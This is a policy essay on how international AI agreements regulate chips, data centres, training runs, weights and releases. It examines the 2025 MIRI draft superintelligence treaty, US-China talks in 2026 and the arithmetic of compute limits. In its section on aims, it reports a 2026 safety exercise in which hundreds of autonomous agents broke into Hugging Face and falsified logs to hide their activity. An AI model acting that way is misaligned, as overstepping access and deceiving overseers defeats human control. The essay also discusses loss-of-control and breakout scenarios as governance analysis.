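# How the choice of what an AI agreement regulates can set its aims against each other

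## What an AI agreement can regulate and what it is meant to achieve

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments make commitments about how they, and the companies under their laws, build and use AI systems. The term "AI" is too vague for a rule that anyone could check, so drafters have to name something definite, such as a number of chips, a type of building, a computation above a certain size, a computer file or the launch of a product. An agreement's regulated object is whatever it counts, limits or inspects. Its aim is the reduction in harm that the parties hope to achieve.

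Drafters tend to choose the object of regulation on technical grounds, because inspectors must be able to find it. But every object also has owners, users and substitutes, and a rule that serves one aim can set back another through its effects on any of these. Sometimes any rule on the object would do this damage, so drafters need to choose a different object. In other cases the damage comes from the agreement's terms, such as a clause on who keeps the chips or who gets an exemption, and drafters can avoid it by rewriting the clause.

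### From chips to release

Building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, starts with chips, the specialised processors sold for use in data centres. At this stage, an inspector can count chips as they leave the factory or cross a border. Because chips differ in speed, the count is usually given in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

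Developers train a frontier model on thousands of chips wired together in a data centre, which needs heavy cooling and a large supply of power. An inspector can count the installed chips, read the electricity meter and compare both with what the owner declared. A monitored site is a declared data centre whose chips and their use are open to inspection.

The developer then carries out a training run, in which the machines process a large amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a training limit caps that number. To estimate it, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second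 and working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate assumes that the chips spent all 100 days training a single model rather than, for example, answering customers' questions. To check that, the inspector needs the operator's records or some measuring device on the machines.

The training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes trained models, along with data and algorithms, as goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others. This makes weights difficult to inspect. Inspectors can list the authorised holders and examine their security, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists, because a thief who copies the file leaves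 the original in place.

Finally, an agreement can regulate a model's release. A developer may keep the weights and offer the model over the internet, or publish the weights as an open-weight model that anyone can download. A public release is easy to notice, and an inspector can check which tests the developer ran beforehand and who has access afterwards. But a developer can run many copies of a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and an inspector who waits for the release misses this use.

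### Four aims, and verification as a means

An AI agreement can aim to prevent loss of control, an outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. The concern is that an episode like one in July 2026 could happen on a larger scale and that humans could not stop it. During a safety exercise that month, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that the American broadcaster VOA cites in *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

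Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had misuse in mind in May 2026 when he spoke of a protocol with China to keep models away from "nonstate actors", as quoted in Brookings's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

Racing means that states or companies speed up AI development and drop precautions because each fears that a rival will succeed first. The pressure to race grows when rivals are close. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

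Finally, concentration of power means that a few states, companies or people have lasting control of advanced AI and others cannot check them. The aim of preventing this can conflict with the aim of ending a race even before anyone has chosen what to regulate, because a race also ends when one side wins it permanently.

Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. It reduces no harm by itself, although people often list it beside these four aims, because even perfect inspection does not help if the agreement regulates the wrong object. It is useful because it makes limits acceptable to the parties. A government that halts a training programme gives something up for nothing if a rival secretly continues its own, so it will want to know that it would find out. This puts pressure on drafters to regulate what inspectors can most easily see, which may not be what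 matters most for the harm in question.

### How an object chosen for one aim can harm another

An agreement can decide who holds what it regulates. Suppose three states agree to keep all advanced chips in six inspected data centers on their own soil. Inspectors could then monitor every large training run, and every other government would have to ask one of the three for computing time. Inspection is easier when there are few data centers, but it does not require those three states to own them. Much of the harm would therefore come from the agreement's terms rather than from the choice to regulate chips.

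Regulation may also take the regulated object away from people who would have used it well. For example, a treaty that forbids the release of any model able to find flaws in software would deny a tool to criminals, but also to a technician at a district hospital who would have found and fixed a flaw in her own network. The treaty would therefore limit defensive diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to the people who protect software, health and infrastructure. An exemption for defenders would help the technician if someone can tell defenders from attackers when they apply.

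Activity can also move to something that nobody counts. If an agreement caps every training run at 10^25 FLOP, a company that reaches the cap could spend its money on better algorithms instead and, two years later, train a stronger model with half the computation. The inspectors' figures would be correct throughout, but they wouldn't measure the improvement in algorithms. The agreement can reduce this problem, for example with a cap that falls as methods improve, but a lower cap also restricts smaller and more harmless projects.

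### Why regulators favour computing power

People who design AI agreements have focused more on computing power (or "compute") than on anything else between the chip factory and the launch. A 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and the AI 2040 proposal both rely on monitored chips. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating compute. Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable, meaning that a government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a file. It is also quantifiable, as the FLOP calculation shows. Finally, a few actors dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits, so a rule that binds a few firms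 reaches most of the supply.

Governments could use these properties to see who is developing what, to steer resources towards some projects and to block others. The paper's examples include compulsory reports from cloud providers, an international register of chips, and controls that require several parties to consent to a risky training run. Among its options for steering resources, redistributing AI development within and across countries would spread computing power out, whereas a joint AI megaproject would concentrate it. Both options involve the same chips, so whether an agreement on compute spreads or concentrates power depends on its terms.

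Sastry and colleagues foresaw most of the problems that regulating compute could cause. Monitoring can intrude on personal privacy and leak commercial or strategic secrets, and control over compute can centralise power. Progress in algorithms and hardware makes any fixed threshold less effective, and some narrow models are dangerous even though they need little compute. Those shut out by a control have a reason to divert chips, get round the rules or build their own supply chain. The suggested guardrails include leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy by technical means and periodically revisiting the list of controlled technologies. Exempting small-scale computing spares many harmless users but also lets through the dangerous narrow models that Sastry and colleagues warn about, and no wording of the exemption will remove that trade-off. They did not agree among themselves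 on which mechanisms would be desirable, and they thought that fine details of design could decide whether a policy does good or harm on balance.

Some tools for verifying a compute agreement are much more mature than others. In 2024 the paper described some ideas as being in pilot and others as needing fundamental research. Events in 2026 tested only the simplest tool, a record of who has which chips, and that record has gaps. Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, as Anews reported in *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Chinese companies had also been renting computing power from data centres in third countries, which new US rules are meant to stop. A rented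 chip stays in its declared building, so even an accurate register would not show who was using it.

The predicted move to a separate supply chain is also under way. Anews reports that Alibaba is training the next generation of its flagship Qwen model on in-house chips and that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is said to be using Huawei's. The latest controls have reportedly slowed several Chinese models, but a record of American sales will not include the chips that China makes for itself.

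This evidence comes from export controls, where one government tries to track goods in countries that may not want to help. Counting should be easier under an agreement, because the parties would have consented to inspection. Given that consent, a fair assessment at the end of 2026 is that ordinary inspection could probably confirm the number of chips at a declared site, that finding undeclared chips is unreliable, and that knowing what a chip has computed, and for whom, still depends heavily on the operator's honesty. Nobody has a method for counting copies of model weights.

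### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI safety in May 2024, then froze them for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The freeze ended when President Donald Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 and the two agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced a channel for incidents involving AI and promised another exchange by November. According to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese State Council calls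 them the "AI Dialogue".

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two governments allow.

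The United States and China held more meetings in November but produced little text. On the 10th Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the contacts as technical and said there was nothing to announce, IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The Taiwanese outlet UDN then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round was confirmed for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks.

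Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Global Times's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

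A wider agreement looks even more distant. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

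The two governments have announced no arrangement that counts or limits chips, data centres, training runs or weights. The exchange on testing before release comes closest to regulating something, but it isn't binding. Chips are subject to unilateral rules and remain a source of dispute. The US Commerce Department issued its restrictions on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and on 4 December Beijing warned against a "technological iron curtain". China has meanwhile proposed its own export controls, on AI tools rather than chips. Anews reports that they would cover Chinese tools that are capable of hacking and were trained on sensitive data.

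## Chips gathered in monitored sites: the draft superintelligence treaty of 2025

Governments that wanted to count chips by agreement could start from a full draft treaty, with a commentary on each article, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its main aim is to prevent loss of control. The draft caps training runs and bans some research, but nobody could enforce the cap without knowing where the chips are, so much of the text deals with finding chips, gathering them in declared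 buildings and settling who may inspect those buildings.

### Which chips the draft covers

Governments would have to declare every "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would be a covered cluster, but two would not. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the threshold by accident. Universities might, because a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about this size, according to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026.

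Scher and colleagues derived the threshold of sixteen H100s from the draft's limit on training runs. Sixteen H100s would have to run for about two years to reach that limit, which makes cheating with a small undeclared cluster impractical. A lower threshold would leave less room for cheating, but smaller clusters are harder to find. The threshold is a best guess, and they expect it might have to fall to eight.

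Owners could keep smaller sets of chips where they were, without inspection, as long as they did not link the sets together or move them between sites to avoid monitoring.

### How governments would find and move the chips

Article V gives each government 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find, list and gather its covered clusters. An appendix to the draft sets a slower timetable. Monitoring would start on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100, and governments would have two years to find the rest. The appendix's timetable is more believable, because methods that find a large data centre quickly do not work on a rack of servers in a basement.

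Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 chips by its size, its waste heat and its electrical substation. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter draws as much power as a large data centre and could hide one. For smaller clusters, officials would check owners' compulsory reports against the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Governments could also interview the technicians who build data centres, pay owners to hand chips in, protect whistleblowers and run sting operations against smugglers.

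The records would be incomplete from the start. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is so wide that American inspectors could not tell whether a Chinese declaration was 500,000 chips short.

Most of the world's AI chips are already in a fairly small number of large facilities. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are once inspectors had secured them. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into larger buildings. Their owners would keep legal title and use the chips remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Each government would gather the chips within its own jurisdiction, so this step would not move chips between countries.

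After that, every government would update its register every 90 days with the location, type and quantity of its chips and, where available, their serial numbers. A government would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until witnesses certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report chips as broken and repair them in secret.

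### Why fewer sites make inspection easier

Many of the costs of inspection depend on the number of buildings rather than the number of chips. The US nuclear regulator, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. If a country with one million H100-equivalents kept two inspectors at each site, it would need 40 inspectors for 20 data centres of 50,000 chips each. Spreading the same chips across 1,000 sites of 1,000 each would raise that to 2,000 inspectors and require fifty times as many sets of cameras and seals.

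Gathering chips in declared sites also makes inspection results more certain. If every legal cluster must be in a declared building, an inspector who finds 500 networked chips in an undeclared warehouse has found a violation, whatever the chips were doing. Without this rule, the inspector would have to establish what the chips had computed, which is much harder.

Scher and colleagues also have a military reason for gathering the chips. They want to limit breakout, in which one party tries to build superintelligence before the others can stop it. Chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, in an emergency, easier to disable or destroy. A government that knows this has less reason to attempt a breakout.

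The draft concedes that gathering chips might be unnecessary if they could report reliably on their own use. By its estimate, which draws on an earlier one, mechanisms able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips could take one or two more. Chips therefore need to be gathered because today's hardware is not secure enough, and that need could fade within a decade if someone pays for the research.

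### Who would inspect and who would decide

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared computations to check that the results match. If they could not establish what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. At sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated methods. This would presumably benefit the states with the largest secret data centres most, and Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might consider it unfair.

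A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would do the day-to-day work. It would report to an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the director-general and set policy and the budget. It would act only by consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Amendments to the treaty would take effect once the council agreed on them. Other parties could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their proposals.

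The two council members would also have powers inside other countries. If a company in France wanted to do a training run large enough to need approval, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to consent in writing at the site. The technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but not to other parties as of right.

If a government suspected an undeclared site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year. But the council would have to approve each one by consensus. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in Sichuan, China could block the visit. If the suspected site were in Brazil, the United States and China could together order the inspection, and Brazil could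 object to particular inspectors but not to the visit. The draft is therefore weakest in the United States and China, where a covert project would be most dangerous, and each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to watch the other.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council is practical because no agreement on AI can work without the United States and China, and a body with few members can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They expect that other powerful states may join, and they leave the membership to negotiation. In its summary, MIRI is less definite about expansion and describes the council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

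### Sites, users and rule-makers

Critics of such a treaty often object that it would concentrate AI. That can mean that the chips are in a few places, that only a few people can use them, or that a few governments make the rules. Each can happen without the others. For example, a hundred countries could rent time on chips in one data centre under rules they had all voted on. Two governments could also dictate the rules for chips spread across a hundred countries.

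The draft gathers chips within each country but leaves the division between countries roughly as it was on the day of signing. Over time, it would also tend to make that division hard to change. The council could cap the world's annual production of AI chips. Parties could normally buy chips from one another, but could transfer chip-making equipment only if the council agreed by consensus. A country without advanced factories would therefore need both American and Chinese permission to build them. Because AI chips typically last only a few years, control over production would soon bring control over the world's stock.

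AI chip production was already concentrated when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make these logic chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, another essential part. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic position would complicate signing a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

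How the finished chips are divided among countries is much less certain. Scher and colleagues ask governments to find out where the world's AI chips are as one of their first steps, before any treaty.

Members would have fairly good access to the chips. Their companies and universities could keep running existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for fields such as medicine. Non-members would have poor access, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. They could still rent computing time in member states, although Scher and colleagues mention that members could ban this too.

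Rule-making is the most concentrated of the three. Two governments would set the thresholds, approve the inspections and amend the text. Regulating chips does not require this, because an inspector can count the chips in a building equally well whether she was sent by two governments or fifty.

### The day after a collapse

A treaty's effect on power also depends on what each state is left with if the treaty fails. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, all in monitored sites. State A hosts 7 million, State B hosts 2 million, and twenty other states host 50,000 each. Companies from those twenty states also own 500,000 of the chips in State A, which they use remotely. State A then expels the inspectors, and by the next day nobody is complying with the agreement.

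State A now has 7 million chips. The foreign companies still legally own their half million, but State A controls the buildings, the power supply and the network cables, and can cut the owners off at any time. State B has 2 million. Each of the others has 50,000, as long as no one attacks them.

These shares determine how fast each state could train a model. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. State A could then finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's ceiling, in about 40 hours. State B would need about six days, and one of the small states nearly eight months. The first two figures are too low, because chips in distant data centres cannot easily work together on one run and preparing a run takes time. But State A would still start with 140 times as many chips as each small state, and it would no longer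 need anyone's permission to use them.

If States A and B were the two members of the council, they would also know, unlike the other states, where all the chips are, because the technical body sent them every other state's register while the treaty lasted. They could now use those registers, which were meant to aid inspection, as a list of targets. The small states also gathered their chips into a few buildings, which makes the chips easier to destroy.

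The treaty caused only part of this imbalance. State A hosted most of its 7 million chips before it signed, and without a treaty it might have added millions more. The treaty created the list and gathered the small states' chips together. Those states' companies also left half a million chips in State A because the treaty seemed to protect them.

Under the draft, a state that leaves in an orderly way must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to a place approved by the council or make them permanently unusable. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. In practice, these exit rules would mainly disarm weaker states. A state with 50,000 chips would probably have to comply, but State A is unlikely to ship out 7 million chips, and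 as a council member it could veto the destination.

Scher and colleagues mention stricter options that they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, an idea related to the mutual destruction of compute in the AI 2040 proposal. Chips could be made to stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. Or the parties could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. In the example, this last option would leave State A with far fewer than 7 million chips after a withdrawal, but the third countries would gain a great deal of power and need some protection from State A's army.

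### Why restraint tends to centralise development

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports efforts to make a slowdown possible. In a 2026 essay, however, he says his most salient worry about these efforts is that they could concentrate power. He starts with regulation inside a country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete and keep their designs from one another. An AI regulator could work the same way. Each company would submit evidence that its next model is safe, and officials would approve or refuse the model without ever controlling it.

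This separation is hard to maintain between rival states. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international body would need to see how the developer built it. Some of the body's staff would come from China or might secretly work for it, so Washington would have to assume that the developer's methods would leak. Beijing would assume the same about Chinese methods. Any leak would also help covert projects, which could use the methods on their hidden chips. No third party exists that both governments would trust with such secrets.

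That leaves few ways to approve new models. The rivals could share their methods freely, perhaps in a joint project, but the leader would lose its advantage. One country or coalition could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else while deciding for itself what was safe to build. Or nobody would approve new models, and development would stop. A joint project and limits imposed by force would both leave fewer actors in control of advanced AI. Carlsmith is especially uneasy about restraint imposed through AI-powered military dominance, even by democracies.

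The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem during the halt, because it prohibits the frontier models that would be hardest to judge. Developers of the mid-sized runs it allows lose secrecy, since they must show their code and data to the technical body. The problem returns when the parties want to end the halt. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. A treaty that concentrates rule-making at the start could therefore end by concentrating development too, and the draft has no rules about who would run the project or share in its results.

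Carlsmith leaves open whether restraint does more harm than good. AI development without restraint also concentrates power, in companies and governments, and a slowdown would give societies time to strengthen their checks on both. Leaving the question open seems right, because the answer depends on terms that nobody has negotiated yet.

### What wider membership did to inspection in arms control

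The history of arms control suggests that remedying a council of two by admitting more states could weaken inspection. In a set of 128 agreements, those between two parties tended to combine strong inspection rights with heavy obligations. Agreements with many parties gave members more room to consult but weaker powers to inspect. Monitoring powers and compliance burdens also rose almost together, while states' means of contesting findings against them increased less.

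This pattern concerns what treaties contain, not how well they worked, and it has exceptions. One is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and under which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But the treaty combined wide membership with serious inspection partly by exempting the nuclear powers' arsenals from inspection. India rejected these terms as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons.

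The MIRI draft combines a two-party treaty at the centre with a worldwide one around it. The two powers must at least open their own data centres, which makes the draft fairer than the nuclear precedent. For everyone else, the terms resemble that precedent. Other parties carry the full burden of declaring and gathering their chips, and they can dispute a finding only before the council that may have made it.

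The consensus rule makes challenge inspections harder to approve as the council grows. Suppose that each member would approve a justified inspection nine times out of ten, independently of the others. A council of two would approve 81 per cent of such inspections, but a council of ten would approve only 35 per cent, because any member can block a visit. Under majority voting, a council of ten would approve almost all of them. Wider membership therefore weakens inspection largely because of the voting rule, but persuading the United States and China to accept a rule under which others could outvote them might be the hardest part of the negotiation.

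### What the proposed remedies would change

Scher and colleagues reply to the charge that their plan would enable authoritarian rule. They accept that officials could abuse central chip sites, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course is far more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence. A halt would prevent this and leave time to design better institutions.

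If superintelligence is as powerful as they expect, this is a strong argument for some treaty. It concerns the most extreme concentration of use, in which a few people control a system that nobody can resist. It does not justify a council of two, because a treaty with a broader council could stop the same company. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near will also give the argument less weight, since they will see the treaty's concentration of rule-making as certain and the danger it prevents as speculative.

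Gathering the chips need not reduce the number of people who can use them, because the chips can stay privately owned and be used remotely. A university whose 40 chips moved to a government-approved site could still use them every day. This protection lasts only as long as the agreement does, and in the example of the collapse, remote users were the first to lose their chips.

Advocates of "multi-sovereign" control of AI want to spread the power to stop dangerous projects among states. A new international organisation would bring most frontier computing power into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Both the organisation and every participating state would be able to monitor the work and help to halt it. The means of halting it would range from switches that states operate collectively to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. This is meant to keep the organisation,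 or any state that captured it, from using the chips to dominate the rest.

Shared switches would end the council's monopoly on one important decision, whether to stop. In every other respect, the plan concentrates more than the MIRI draft does. It puts frontier chips in fewer places and development in a single organisation, the outcome Carlsmith worries about. A state whose only power is its switch also has no say in what the organisation builds or who benefits.

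Much would depend on how many states must agree to shut the facilities down. Suppose 40 states could each shut them down alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. The chance of at least one such shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. If 30 of the 40 had to agree, accidents and blackmail would be rare, but a government that wanted to misuse the chips would need only 11 states on its side to keep them running.

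The switches would also have to resist tampering by the state that hosts the chips, which can take its time dismantling the machines. MIRI estimates that hardware able to withstand this is still years away. Until it exists, a shared switch in State A's data centres would probably delay State A rather than stop it, and its neighbours would have to judge whether the delay gave them enough time to act.

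Carlsmith suggests other, less drastic guardrails, such as dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do and adding sunset clauses, so that powers expire unless the parties renew them. Scher and colleagues also mention narrow legal authority, transparency and controls that need several parties' consent. The draft itself bars inspectors from carrying data or storage devices out of a training facility.

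These measures would mostly reduce a few governments' control over the rules. A sunset clause would require the United States and China to win the other parties' agreement again every few years, if it gave those parties a vote. An appeals panel outside the council would let a state like Brazil contest a finding. Neither measure would require anyone to move a chip or close a site to inspectors, so drafters could adopt both without weakening verification. But the measures would not address State A's 7 million chips. Only a different distribution of data centres, or hardware that its host cannot unlock, could do that.

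## Training limits and research bans in the same draft treaty

Even if governments know where every chip is, they still have to agree on what people may do with them. The MIRI draft mainly limits the size of training runs. These limits work only while building a dangerous model takes a lot of computation, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount. Scher and colleagues therefore added a ban on research that produces such algorithms, but this research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

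### What the limits permit

Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep together outside a monitored site, take about a week to do that much computation. Scher and colleagues consider models of this size harmless so far.

A developer's government would have to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and the American and Chinese inspectors could refuse the run or ask for changes. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

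The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. This limit is below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, so it would have reached the limit about a third of the way through.

The draft treaty sets a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models (post-training). By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. No treaty could recall those files, so people could keep running the models and adjusting them lightly, but they could not legally do enough further training to change the models much.

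Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. Their draft limits the size of training runs instead, because inspectors can estimate that and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If models of a permitted size became more capable, the technical body could lower the limits.

### Why a limit makes better algorithms more valuable

A model's capability depends roughly on the amount of training computation multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses it. For a company already at the legal limit on computation, doubling efficiency would therefore raise capability about as much as doubling the limit.

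This pushes money and talent towards algorithms, the input that inspectors are least able to count. A new algorithm may be a few pages of code, which its inventor can test on a small cluster and carry across a border in her head.

A short calculation shows how long a fixed limit would last. Let C be the FLOP needed for some dangerous capability when the treaty is signed, L the training limit, and g the factor by which better algorithms reduce the requirement each year. After t years the capability needs C/g^t FLOP, which falls to the limit when

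t = ln(C/L) / ln(g).

Suppose the capability needs 10^26 FLOP at signing, a hundred times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for g, taken from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. At that rate, a model with the capability could be trained within the limit after about 4.2 years. After 8.4 years, training it would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and anyone with sixteen H100s could do it in a week without reporting it.

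| Yearly factor g | Years until the model needs 10^24 FLOP | Years until it needs 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The rate of 3 is an estimate from data, while the rates of 6 and 60 are assumptions used to show how quickly the limit would fail if progress sped up, for example because AI systems did much of the research. C is also a guess, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. If the true figure were 10^28 rather than 10^26, the limit would last 4.2 years longer at a rate of 3, but 1.1 years longer at a rate of 60.

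Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same study by Ho and others. If a laboratory made a discovery of that size just after the signing and kept it secret, the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.4, and inspectors would have no warning.

Governments could try to keep up by lowering the limit. At a rate of 3, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which is less than the draft initially lets anyone use without permission. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring would shrink from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips, and later for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

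A training limit also does not cover the computation a model uses to answer a question. OpenAI's o-series models, introduced in 2024, do better on hard problems by using more computation on each answer. A discovery that made this method much more effective could make existing models more capable without further training.

### Whether the limit would slow research by itself

The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under the treaty. They might improve more slowly, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong made this argument in 2026, below a post by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2040 proposal. One thought about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or computing power. Another thought heavily restricting the supply of computing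 power might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research on algorithms continued.

These are opinions, and neither participant cited a study, but the effect could be large. The 4.2 years in the table would become about 42 if a treaty stopped 90 per cent of algorithmic progress, and 8.4 if it only halved the pace.

The MIRI draft would probably achieve less than this without its research ban, because it limits the size of each run but leaves most of the chips in use. A company with 100,000 H100s in a monitored site could run about 6,250 experiments a week, each just under 10^22 FLOP and none needing approval. These experiments would miss methods that help only in very large runs. But a developer trying to get round the limit needs methods that work below it, and could test them at the size it meant to use. The argument about experiments is more persuasive for a treaty that also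 takes away most of the chips.

### What the research ban covers

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. It covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. It includes chip design partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find. The ban could expand to approaches other than today's machine learning if they began to look promising.

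A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if they let the division see it. Nobody could do, fund, teach, host or publish "banned" research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

Research on one application can produce results that are useful in others. Suppose a team that models proteins finds a way of filtering data that also halves the cost of training a general language model. Under the draft, the team would have to report the discovery to a national agency through a secure channel and could be forbidden to publish it.

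Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would be a more serious difficulty. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote in the LessWrong discussion that solving alignment is probably impossible without some progress in algorithms as a side effect. The draft halts development to give researchers time to solve alignment, but Article VIII, read strictly, would stop some of their work. The division could avoid this by classing alignment research as controlled, though it would have to decide how much extra capability to accept.

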